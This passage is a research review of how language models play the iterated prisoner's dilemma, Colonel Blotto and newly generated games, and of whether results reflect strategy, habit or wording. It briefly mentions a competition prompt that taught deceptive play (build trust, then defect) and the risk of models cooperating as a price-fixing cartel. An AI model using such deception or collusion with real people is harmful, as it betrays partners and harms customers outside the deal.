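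Some matches should omit prediction questions, because Akata and colleagues found that asking for a prediction can improve play. In others, the prompt could name the opponent's type, sometimes falsely. A model whose beliefs guide its choices should defect more against a supposed permanent cooperator than against a supposed Grim Trigger, even when the history is identical. Tit for Tat could serve as a scripted baseline throughout. It would cooperate with every opponent in both pools and earn a respectable score, but would fail the test.

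## Whether cooperation reflects strategy, habit or wording

A language model that cooperates in 90% of the rounds of an iterated prisoner's dilemma may have calculated that cooperation earns more points. It may also be agreeable because companies train their chatbots to be, be repeating the well-known advice to play Tit for Tat, or have misread the rules. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the cooperation rate alone, so they have varied the horizon, the payoffs, the wording and the opponents to see which changes affect it. Their results point to different explanations for different models. Some of the behavior of older and smaller models came from misreading the rules, and small changes of wording can shift even a recent model's cooperation rate by tens of percentage points.

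The explanations make different predictions about what a model will do when the game changes:

| Explanation | The game will probably end soon | New payoffs make defection pay | The moves get new names | The opponent ignores the player's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Defects | Defects | No change | Defects once it notices |
| Agreeableness | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | May cooperate less | Still cooperates |
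| Recall of Tit for Tat | Cooperates first, then copies | Cooperates first, then copies | Cooperates less if it no longer recognises the game | Copies the last move |
| Misreading | No sensible pattern | No sensible pattern | May follow the name or position of an option | No sensible pattern |

A model that cooperates to raise its partner's score should still do so after the moves are renamed, because the payoffs still show which move helps the partner, whereas a model that only responds to kind-sounding words should not. The explanations can also overlap, since a model might recall Tit for Tat and then check by arithmetic that it suits the game.

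### Checking that a model understands the game

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) checked whether language models understood the prompt before interpreting their moves. They tested GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, all now several generations old. In every round of three 100-round games, they asked each model about the rules, the history and the running totals, with questions such as what the lowest possible payoff was or what a player had done in round 5. The models answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time.

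The questions also helped the researchers improve their prompt. An earlier version left out the running totals, so Llama 2 had to add up the history itself and often made mistakes. When the researchers added the totals, its answers about them became almost perfect.

Llama 2 did not always use the history of play sensibly. Against an opponent that defected in every round, it switched to defection within about 5 to 10 rounds, as it should. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the full history, it began to cooperate again and was cooperating fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 combined a preference for positive words with difficulty in using long prompts. Its average over 100 rounds would have made it look forgiving, although there was no reason to forgive an opponent that never cooperated. Llama 3 and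 GPT-3.5 did not have this problem.

### Opponents that cooperate at random

In their main experiment, Fontana and colleagues matched each model with opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability, whatever the model did. They varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games of 100 rounds at each setting. Before each move, the models saw the previous ten rounds.

Defection is always the best response to such an opponent. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, defecting gains an average of 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p points a round with the usual payoffs, so it gains more against a friendlier opponent. The table gives the approximate cooperation rates that three scripted players would have over 100 rounds:

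| Opponent's cooperation rate | Tit for Tat | Grim Trigger | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 3% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that defected at least 60% of the time. Its cooperation rate rose most steeply as the opponent's defection rate fell from 40% to 30%, and it was especially forgiving below 30%. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with every opponent that ever defected, but almost always with one that never did, which is close to Grim Trigger. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate changed more gradually. It cooperated 20% to 40% of the time with opponents that mostly defected, and it did not always cooperate even with an opponent that never defected.

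All three models mostly reciprocated, but each had its own threshold. They cooperated less with hostile opponents, so agreeableness alone can't explain the results. Recall of Tit for Tat doesn't fit well either, because when Fontana and colleagues compared the models' moves with those of well-known strategies, Grim Trigger and permanent cooperation fitted best. The models also didn't calculate the best response, although Llama 3 came close to it against most opponents.

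The title's claim that the models are nicer than humans is less well supported, because it relies on earlier experiments in which people did not face the same random opponents.

### When the most cooperative model understood least

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) found a more suspicious kind of cooperation. They tested three small open models that can reason before answering: Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 Reasoning and Cogito 14B. In their prompts, they called cooperation "action_a" and defection "action_b" to avoid the associations of the usual words.

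Six copies of one model played each tournament. In the first condition, each copy played all the others for its own score. In the second, the copies formed two teams of three and played only members of the other team, aiming for the highest team score. In the third, they played both team-mates and rivals, aiming for a high score for themselves and their team. The researchers ran each condition five times per model. The table gives the cooperation rate over all rounds, and then in the first round of a match, when players did not know who their opponent was.

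| Condition | Qwen3 | Phi-4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 22%, 27% | 21%, 29% | 50%, 61% |
| Team against team | 23%, 26% | 13%, 29% | 59%, 71% |
| Both combined | 32%, 39% | 43%, 43% | 55%, 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition. Tonini and Galke compare this result with a theory of human evolution in which rivalry between groups and repeated contact together make people more cooperative.

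A simpler explanation is that the players calculated what would raise their team's score. Two team-mates earn 6 points for their team if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. A player who wants a high team score should therefore cooperate with a team-mate whatever the team-mate does, so their match is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Tonini and Galke report that most of the increase in cooperation came from matches between team-mates, as this explanation predicts. The first-round increase is harder to interpret, but two of each player's five opponents were team-mates, so cooperating with an unknown opponent could help the team.

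Cogito was the most cooperative model in every condition. It also scored clearly lowest on comprehension questions asked after the matches, while Phi-4 scored highest and Qwen3 was a close second. Tonini and Galke suspect that Cogito cooperated because of built-in biases or superficial pattern matching, not deliberate strategy.

Cogito's rates support this suspicion. A player choosing at random would cooperate half of the time in every condition, and Cogito cooperated in 50% to 59% of all rounds. Its first-round rates were higher, but action_a was always the cooperative move and always came first in the rules, so a preference for the first option would look the same as a preference for cooperation. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-theoretic scenarios, models scored an average of 10.5 percentage points lower when the options appeared in random order. Swapping the two labels in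 half of the matches would have tested whether Cogito had a similar preference.

The link between low comprehension and high cooperation is uncertain because it depends on one of three models. Some questions also asked about the opponent's strategy, so a model could answer them badly and still know the payoffs.

### The same payoffs in different words

*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) is the best-known test of wording. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four single-round games in five settings, including a meeting between chief executives and a chat between friends. Each model played each combination of game and setting 300 times.

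The games used similar payoffs in different orders. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is always better. In Snowdrift, a player should cooperate only if the other defects, and in Stag Hunt only if the other cooperates. In Prisoner's Delight, cooperation is always better. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read the cooperation rates for two of the settings off the published charts, so the figures are approximate. Each cell gives the rate for the business meeting first, then the rate for the chat between friends.

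| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9%, 32% | 0%, 99% | 3%, 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13%, 34% | 0%, 99% | 14%, 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17%, 34% | 82%, 100% | 57%, 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19%, 43% | 100%, 100% | 86%, 100% |

In the business meeting, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 responded strongly to the payoffs. In the chat between friends, they almost always cooperated, whatever the game. GPT-3.5 responded little to the payoffs in either setting. Lorè and Heydari found that, across all five settings, context influenced GPT-3.5 more than the game did, while the reverse was true of GPT-4.

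GPT-3.5's results in Prisoner's Delight are a clear sign of misreading. In the business meeting scenario, it defected 81% of the time although cooperation earned more whatever the other player did. Lorè and Heydari's preprint, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), includes an explanation in which GPT-3.5 justified defecting by claiming that 2 points were more than 3. Misreading can also produce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma between friends, LLaMa-2 described 5 points as the highest possible score, then mentioned that defecting could earn 10, and cooperated. Both explanations are isolated examples, because in the main experiment the models answered with one letter and gave no reasons.

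A model can also be consistent across settings without playing well. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 looks more robust to wording than the other two models mainly because it rarely cooperated in either setting.

The difference between the two settings overstates the effect of wording, because the prompts also changed the goal. In the business prompt, the goal was to choose the strategy that would bring the firm the largest profit. In the prompt about friends, it was to make the choice that would most benefit the friendship and fit the player's values. Both prompts then added the goal of scoring as many points as possible, but cooperating with a friend could still reasonably count as following the instructions.

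*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* describes two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, ten rounds and goal of maximising points. One version names the game and offers the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other leaves out the name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. The comparison still changes two things at once, because the second version is both more moral in tone and harder to recognise as the prisoner's dilemma.

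Changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning can greatly affect how often a model cooperates. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told GPT-5.2 to be a strategic player who maximises its payoff. They wrote this description as plain prose, as a bullet list or as a table, and ran each version 30 times. In ten-round games, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by 76 percentage points between two of the formats. The same change moved another model's rate by only 1 point. None of the four explanations predicts that formatting would affect a player who understands the game.

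Repetition may explain why such small changes can have such large effects. If two players each cooperate until the other defects, one different opening move can turn ten rounds of cooperation into almost none. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) reports a similar split with no change in the prompt. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model Mixtral 8x7B defected in about 20% of rounds in some games and about 80% in others, so an average would describe hardly any actual game. The only source of variation was a small amount of randomness in how the model picked its words.

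Other tests varied how visible the payoffs were. When *GT-HarmBench* presented 490 prisoner's dilemmas as bare payoffs, models chose defection, the equilibrium move, 91% of the time on average. They cooperated more when the same kind of choice came in a realistic story. Adding the payoffs to the stories raised equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models. So part of the models' cooperation comes from the story, and stating the payoffs removes some of it.

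Another useful control is to multiply every payoff by the same positive number. This leaves every best response unchanged, so a model that only calculates best responses should play as before. According to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), the scale does affect cooperation. The paper also cites earlier findings that the language of the prompt can matter about as much as the choice of model.

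There is some evidence of stability too. Akata and colleagues report that the models' patterns of play in repeated games held up across their robustness checks. When Sobotka and colleagues reworded their repeated games as a chief executive's financial decisions, their probes did not become consistently less accurate at recovering information about the game from inside the models. New wording may therefore change how a model uses information about the game more than whether it has that information.

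### Whether models are repeating what they have read

In Lorè and Heydari's experiments, GPT-4's recall of the prisoner's dilemma distorted its description of another game but did not determine its move. It called Stag Hunt "a classic example of the prisoner's dilemma", although in Stag Hunt mutual cooperation gives both players the highest payoff and neither can gain by defecting from it. GPT-4 still cooperated, on the grounds that an equally clever opponent would see the benefit.

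Researchers often hide the game's name to keep models from relying on recall. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts for a 100-round game that mention neither the name nor prisons, but still call the moves C and D. Tonini and Galke also replaced those labels but kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are familiar from decades of research. Models can also recognize the game in stories that avoid game theory, as Willis and colleagues found with model-written programs. Changing the name, labels and numbers together would disguise the game well, though generating a new game is a stronger safeguard.

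Payne and Alloui-Cros offer three pieces of evidence that the models in their tournaments were reasoning instead of reciting. The models met situations that could not have occurred in earlier tournaments, they played in distinct styles, and they adapted their written reasons to their opponents. The first two are weak evidence. Tit for Tat applies to any history, so a model could use a remembered rule in a new situation, and the distinct styles could be habits produced by different training. The written reasons are better evidence, although they do not always determine the moves.

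A stronger reply is that some models adapt to how long the game is likely to last. A model that could only recite Tit for Tat would open with cooperation however soon the game was likely to end, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected when the chance of ending after each round was 75%. This is good evidence against recall of a fixed strategy but weaker evidence against recall in general, because textbooks also cover why cooperation needs a long future, and a model could have learned to defect in short games without calculating anything.

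Changing the payoffs while keeping the horizon fixed would separate the two. Suppose the game has a 40% chance of ending after each round, and the opponent plays Tit for Tat. The payoffs below are for exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited, in that order.

| Payoffs | Expected total from always cooperating | From always defecting | From alternating, defecting first |
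|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Both sets of payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and its expected length is the same under each. A model that calculates should cooperate under the first set and defect under the second, while a model that relies on a rule about long and short games should make the same choice under both.

The closest existing evidence comes from Pal and colleagues' separate experiments on payoffs and termination probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 generally adjusted their play to both, which calculation explains better than a remembered rule does. Claude Sonnet 4 adjusted to neither but defected in a single-round game, which would fit a habit of cooperating whenever a game is repeated.

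The results in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* are also consistent with habit. In one setting, agents in a mixed population met only once. In the other, they had fixed neighbours and remembered past encounters, which can make cooperation worthwhile. The models did not distinguish between the two settings and responded less than people to what others did. They often fell into a two-round cycle caused by their own behaviour rather than their neighbours'.

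### Changing a model's play from the inside

Chojnacki changed the internal activity of three small models rather than their prompts. A sparse autoencoder, an additional network, breaks this activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name each feature after the kind of text that activates it, such as text about sacrifice. To steer a model, Chojnacki added or subtracted a multiple of one feature in its internal activity, then measured how likely the model was to defect.

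The models chose between a green project (cooperation) and a blue one (defection). Chojnacki tested each feature on all 64 possible histories of three rounds and averaged the probability of defection in the fourth. Without steering, the average was about 55% for the two Gemma models and 70% for Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Feature | Defection with feature added | Defection with feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
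| Gemma 2B | Green | 23% | 95% |
| Gemma 2B | Blue | 80% | 4% |
| Gemma 2B | Sacrifice | 22% | 69% |
| Gemma 2B | Trust | 50% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Environment | 34% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | Environment | 42% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | Good or bad faith | 75% | 47% |

Chojnacki considers the feature for good or bad faith the most promising for making agents safer, but the paper is inconsistent about its effect. The appendix, which the table above follows, reports that adding the feature increases defection, while the main text says that adding it reduces defection. The abstract also overstates the reduction in defection from steering. Its figure of 28 percentage points is the gap between adding the feature and subtracting it, and the reduction compared with unsteered play is about 23 points.

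These experiments show that changing a feature can change a model's choice, but not that the model uses the feature when it cooperates without steering. The trust feature, for example, was not active when the model read the game, and steering with it made almost no difference. Chojnacki also screened 2,339 features in Gemma 2B alone, and a search that large is likely to find some with a strong effect and a fitting name.

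Another problem is that the cooperative project is green, so a feature that makes the word "green" more likely will look cooperative even if it has nothing to do with cooperation. This could explain the large effect of the environment feature, which Chojnacki lists among the unexpected results, since people often use "green" to mean environmentally friendly. Swapping the colours would test this. If the feature still increased cooperation when the cooperative project was blue, it would be affecting more than the choice of a word.

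Researchers could help separate the four explanations by intervening on the steps that each one requires. If a model cooperates because it calculates, changing its internal estimate of the chance that the game will end should change its play in the same way as changing that number in the prompt. If it cooperates only because it is agreeable, changing the estimate should have little effect.

### Cooperation, defection and intentions

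Fontana and colleagues interpret the high cooperation rates of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as a good sign about the models' values, and suggest using such games to test alignment. The game is poorly suited to this because even a completely selfish player would cooperate in a long game with an opponent who reciprocates. A player may also cooperate to exploit its partner later, as some of the model-written programs did.

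Cooperation between players can harm people outside the game. Two firms that secretly agree to keep prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. Lorè and Heydari suggest testing how models behave when cooperating means joining such a cartel. A model that cooperated out of habit in that setting would behave worse than one that defected.

Defection is also poor evidence of bad intentions. Most prompts tell the model to maximise its points, and in a short game it can do so only by defecting. Its opponent is often a script, so defecting often harms no one. Lorè and Heydari raise the possibility that GPT-3.5 defected in Prisoner's Delight out of spite, because defecting hurt both players, but a model that wrongly treats 2 as more than 3 could make the same choice without spite.

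A choice is better evidence of a model's motives if the model knowingly accepts a lower payoff by making it. Llama 3.3 70B may have done so when it cooperated in Pal and colleagues' single-round game, but it may instead have cooperated because it overlooked the sentence that ruled out further rounds.

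## Whether results carry over to other games and settings

In a 2025 competition where the same agents played both games, success in Colonel Blotto was a poor predictor of success in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Models that win newly generated card games, however, also tend to win small board, market and negotiation games. Researchers have also raised models' maths scores by training them on games. But nobody appears to have shown that a score in Blotto or the prisoner's dilemma predicts how a model negotiates or bids for real users.

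### The same agents in both games

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open collection of text games in which language models play each other or people online. The collection began with 57 games and soon had 74. Guertler and colleagues tag each game with up to five skills, such as bluffing or theory of mind, and score a model on a skill by averaging its ratings in the games with that tag. This assumes that games with the same tag measure the same ability, and that assumption needs testing.

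The MindGames competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, which ran on TextArena, is a partial test of whether results carry over. According to *MINDGAMES*, 76 teams submitted 944 agents. One track combined Colonel Blotto with a three-player iterated prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, a word-association game for two teams. In the final stage, one division was limited to open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other allowed any model.

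In Blotto, two players played nine rounds, each dividing up to 20 units among three fields per round. Whoever won more fields won the round, and whoever won more rounds won the match. The prisoner's dilemma lasted five rounds. In each round, the players talked freely and then chose a separate move for each opponent. Payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the player with the highest total won.

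These are the final ratings and win rates in the small-model division. Ratings start at 25.

| Agent | Blotto rating | Blotto wins | Dilemma rating | Dilemma wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 36.8 | 86.7% | 39.3 | 97.9% |
| STARS | 31.8 | 61.9% | 25.1 | 17.8% |
| RLGaming | 29.8 | 48.1% | 19.3 | 1.9% |
| Corleone | 17.4 | 39.9% | 29.0 | 47.5% |
| Odyssean | 5.5 | 1.3% | 18.9 | 7.2% |

The two rankings look similar, with a rank correlation of 0.7, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation (own calculation). Random orderings of five agents would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. The agreement also depends on the agents at the top and bottom. Odyssean came last in Blotto because it forfeited 77 of its 79 games by submitting invalid moves. Removing it lowers the correlation to 0.4, and removing In2AI as well lowers it to −0.5, though the three remaining agents are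 too few to establish a negative relationship.

In2AI had trained its model on the competition's games, so its success in both games is not evidence of transfer either. The team used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded choices more likely. The model, Qwen3-8B, first played against a larger open model instructed to behave in various ways, and later also against GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others.

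The other teams' methods were also specific to each game. STARS had its model write and run code during play, with optimisation routines for Blotto and a record of past cooperation for the dilemma. RLGaming trained its small model on examples that included equilibrium strategies for Blotto and defection strategies for the dilemma. It reported that the model learned to counter particular Blotto allocations and tended to defect throughout the dilemma.

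In the open division, RLGaming used GPT-5 without further training and reached ratings of 46.0 in Blotto and 34.9 in the dilemma. In2AI's best entry in that division reached 44.5 in Blotto and 39.5 in the dilemma. A general model can therefore do well in both games, but RLGaming gave GPT-5 a separate prompt for each. The prompt for the dilemma included deceptive strategies, such as building trust by cooperating early and then defecting.

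### What a third player changes

In a two-player match, a permanent defector never scores less than its opponent. With a third player it can, because the other two can earn points from each other. Suppose that B and C always cooperate with each other and that both play Tit for Tat against A. These are the totals after five rounds under the MindGames rules:

| What A does | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
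| Cooperates throughout | 30 | 30 | 30 | All three |
| Defects against both in the last round only | 34 | 27 | 27 | A |
| Defects against both throughout | 18 | 19 | 19 | B and C |

A defects throughout, earning 10 points in the first round and 2 in each later round. B loses to A in the first round but earns 3 points from C in every round. A would win a four-round game 16 to 15, so B and C need at least five rounds to beat A. This may be why RLGaming's small model won only 5 of its 257 dilemma games.

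In the MindGames version of the three-player dilemma, players choose a separate move for each opponent, so if player A defects, player B can punish A and keep cooperating with player C. In other versions, each player makes one move per round that applies to both opponents. If B retaliates against A in those versions, B's defection also lowers C's score, even though C has cooperated. C may then retaliate against B, ending cooperation between the two.

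The scoring also matters because only the highest total wins, which gives players a reason to finish ahead of the others rather than just earn many points. The published win rates and game counts imply that the small-model division played 302 dilemma games, each with exactly one winner (own calculation). In none of them did all three players cooperate throughout, since that would have produced a three-way tie. This doesn't show that these agents are less cooperative than the models in earlier two-player experiments, because most of those models were told to maximise their own points.

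### How head-to-head ratings work

A rating turns wins and losses into a number that predicts future results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, used the best-known system, Elo, for a benchmark called STAR. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After a match, A's rating changes by 32 × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A player therefore gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent. A player rated 400 points above the opponent gains only about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a defeat.

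MindGames rated agents with TrueSkill, which tracks how uncertain each rating is and can handle games with more than two players. A new agent starts at 25 with an uncertainty of about 8.3, and a surprising result changes its rating more than an expected one.

Both systems summarise an agent's results with one number, although an agent may do well against some opponents and badly against others. Suppose that A, B and a weak agent W play 20 games per pair:

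| Match | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 11–9 |
| A against W | A wins 20–0 |
| B against W | B wins 14–6 |

If we fit Elo ratings so that each agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number, A is about 56 points ahead of B. If we remove the weak opponent W and its games, B is about 35 points ahead of A, so A ranked first only because it could exploit W.

Uneven matchmaking adds to the problem, as Corleone's Blotto results show. Corleone won about 73 of its 183 games, but 71 of those wins came from an opponent's forfeit. Odyssean forfeited 77 games, exactly the total number of forfeits that the other four agents benefited from, so the 71 almost certainly came from Odyssean. When no one forfeited, Corleone won only about 2 of 112 games. Its overall win rate of 40% looks respectable, but TrueSkill discounted most of the easy wins and rated Corleone well below the starting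 value.

The two games also treat invalid moves differently. In Blotto, two invalid moves in a row lose the match, and 8.5% of the final-stage games contained such a forfeit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program replaces an invalid move with cooperation, so *MINDGAMES* records no errors there. An agent that cannot follow the format will look cooperative and be easy to exploit. Odyssean's poor dilemma results could have the same cause as its Blotto forfeits. The competition's published logs contain the agents' original text, so researchers could check this.

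In *AutoHarness* (2026), a language model writes code that keeps an agent's moves within the rules. For an extreme version of TextArena's Colonel Blotto, one learning step was enough to make every move legal. If all agents used such code, Blotto ratings would depend much more on how agents allocate their troops than on whether their moves are legal.

Agents can also seek out easy opponents. In the first stage of MindGames, some raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak agents that the organisers kept online. For the final stage, the organisers froze those agents' ratings and matched submitted agents mainly with each other.

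### GENSTRAT's newly generated games

Models' training data contains a great deal about Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma, so Shadarevian and colleagues built GENSTRAT to generate games that no model has been trained on. Starting from a random seed, the program chooses a deck, hand sizes and a sequence of phases, such as betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and peeking at cards, then assembles a rulebook from prewritten parts. In one game, players hold three cards each and may peek at an opponent's card at a 50% risk of paying a chip, and each King subtracts 3 from the value of a hand.

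The researchers rejected games that were too long or too lopsided under random play, for example if one seat won more than 65% of the decided deals. They kept 2,000 of 12,351 candidates and selected 50 that differed as much as possible. Twelve models then played more than 40,000 matches, each consisting of a single deal with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers described every game on five scales, using simulations instead of the models' results:

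| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the best move now depends on what happens later |
| Opponent dependence | How much the relative value of moves depends on who the opponent is |
| Private information | How much a player gains by planning around its own cards |
| Precision | How costly it is to choose slightly the wrong move |

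GPT-6 Astra led with an average advantage of 0.72 chips per game, closely followed by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 3.3 70B was last at −2.56. On the eight most complex games, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large as on all fifty, or 1.35 times as large after adjusting for larger stakes.

The ranking carried over well. Strengths estimated from the 50 games had a rank correlation of 0.96 with results on ten new games and 0.83 with results on ten generated games without betting. Shadarevian and colleagues then built six further games: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. The correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for the individual games and was 0.95 for all six combined.

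General ability could explain much of this, because the models ranged from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, and a much stronger model will probably do better at most tasks. The researchers controlled for each model's score on LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. The correlation with the six new games remained at 0.90, but with only ten models the plausible range was 0.34 to 1. LMArena is also a weak control because people may prefer an answer for its style, and a hard reasoning benchmark would be better.

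The choice of game mattered more among models of similar overall strength. Across all twelve models, the variation from models doing unusually well or badly on particular games was about a third as large as the variation in overall strength. Without Llama 3.3 70B, which lost heavily almost everywhere, the ratio was about two thirds, though this estimate is very uncertain.

GENSTRAT is probably a poor guide to one-shot Blotto. A single Blotto allocation has no later moves to plan for, and its value depends entirely on the opponent. In GENSTRAT, by contrast, the gap between the top models and the weakest grew by 1.89 chips per game from the third of games with the least temporal contingency to the third with the most, and it shrank as opponent dependence rose. Models that wrote more about the opponent in their reasoning also did not earn more in games where the opponent mattered most.

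There is even less evidence about the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because every match was a single deal and models had little chance to learn how an opponent played. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played almost perfectly in five solved games when they could read the opposing program. When the program was hidden in those games, they scored only 81% and 71% of the way from the worst response to the best. The researchers did not test whether models could work out a hidden program by playing it repeatedly, which is what the iterated prisoner's dilemma requires.

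### Good reasoning that comes too late

STAR tests a different kind of transfer, from reasoning without a time limit to fighting an opponent in real time. Two models command equal armies on a map of hexagons, and each sees only part of the map. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that a model that reasons well in isolation does not necessarily win against an opponent.

When the models took turns with no time limit, those that reason before answering did well. Kimi K2 Thinking won all its matches, while Kimi K2 Instruct won 14%. Qwen3 8B won 30% with reasoning and 8% without. In real-time play, reasoning models often lost to faster ones because they answered too slowly. Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma normally have no time limit, so a good score in either game is weak evidence of how a model would do in jobs that need quick answers.

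### Training on games

If the games exercise general abilities, training a model on them should improve it at other tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tested this through self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself that improves along with it. They trained models on noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game, then evaluated them on eight benchmarks of maths and general reasoning.

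Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and the researchers also report better play in games it was not trained on. They suggest that habits such as calculating expected values and checking cases one by one carried over from the games to maths. Training against fixed opponents did not work, because the model learned to exploit the way those particular opponents played.

Much of this improvement may have little to do with strategy. Training on the three-card poker game alone raised the average to 43.4%, almost as much as training on all three games did. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained to follow instructions, so practice at writing out its reasoning in any task might have helped. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had that training, gained only 2 points.

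Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, provide a useful comparison. They had a language model write new zero-sum games and a second model program each one independently from the same description, and they rejected a game if the two programs disagreed about who had won. The result was 29 families of games with 336 variants. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's play and then let it learn through self-play. The scores are averages over 13 reasoning benchmarks:

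| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitation on reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitation on GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
| Imitation on GameSmith's games, then self-play | 64.9 |

Imitating a larger model on GameSmith's games raised scores by 17 points, while imitating the same model on ordinary reasoning problems raised them by 15.3. Most of the gain at that stage therefore came from copying a stronger model's reasoning, not from the games. Game variety still helped, since scores rose with the number of game families.

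*Stratagem* (2026) warns that self-play can also teach rules of thumb that are useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen". It aims to reward reasoning that transfers, and reports gains in maths and programming after training on three text games. What a model learns can be narrow even within one game, as when RLGaming's small model fitted its Blotto play to particular opponents.

None of these experiments tests transfer between Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma. SPIRAL and GameSmith train only on zero-sum games, in which cooperation never benefits a player, and their main tests are academic questions. No one appears to have published a direct experiment that trains a model on Blotto alone and measures its play in the prisoner's dilemma, then does the reverse.

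### Negotiation, bidding and work for real users

GENSTRAT provides the best evidence on whether results carry over to negotiation, because its ranking also held in the negotiation and market games it generated. Those were small simulated games between models, with complete rules and exact scores. In a real negotiation, a model may have to work out what its own side wants, interpret vague offers and protect a relationship that continues after the deal.

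Results from Blotto may not carry over to bidding. The loops that Kempinski and colleagues built around Llama-2-70B ranked differently in Blotto than in an auction, although both games involve committing limited resources against an unseen opponent. The experiment compared methods built around a single model, so it does not show whether a ranking of models would also change.

Shadarevian and colleagues cite experiments in which models ran a small shop, traded in a marketplace or set prices. Nobody appears to have compared these results with the same models' scores in Blotto or the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison would need many models of similar general ability. Otherwise, a newer model that is better at everything could make any game look like a good predictor of performance in these settings.
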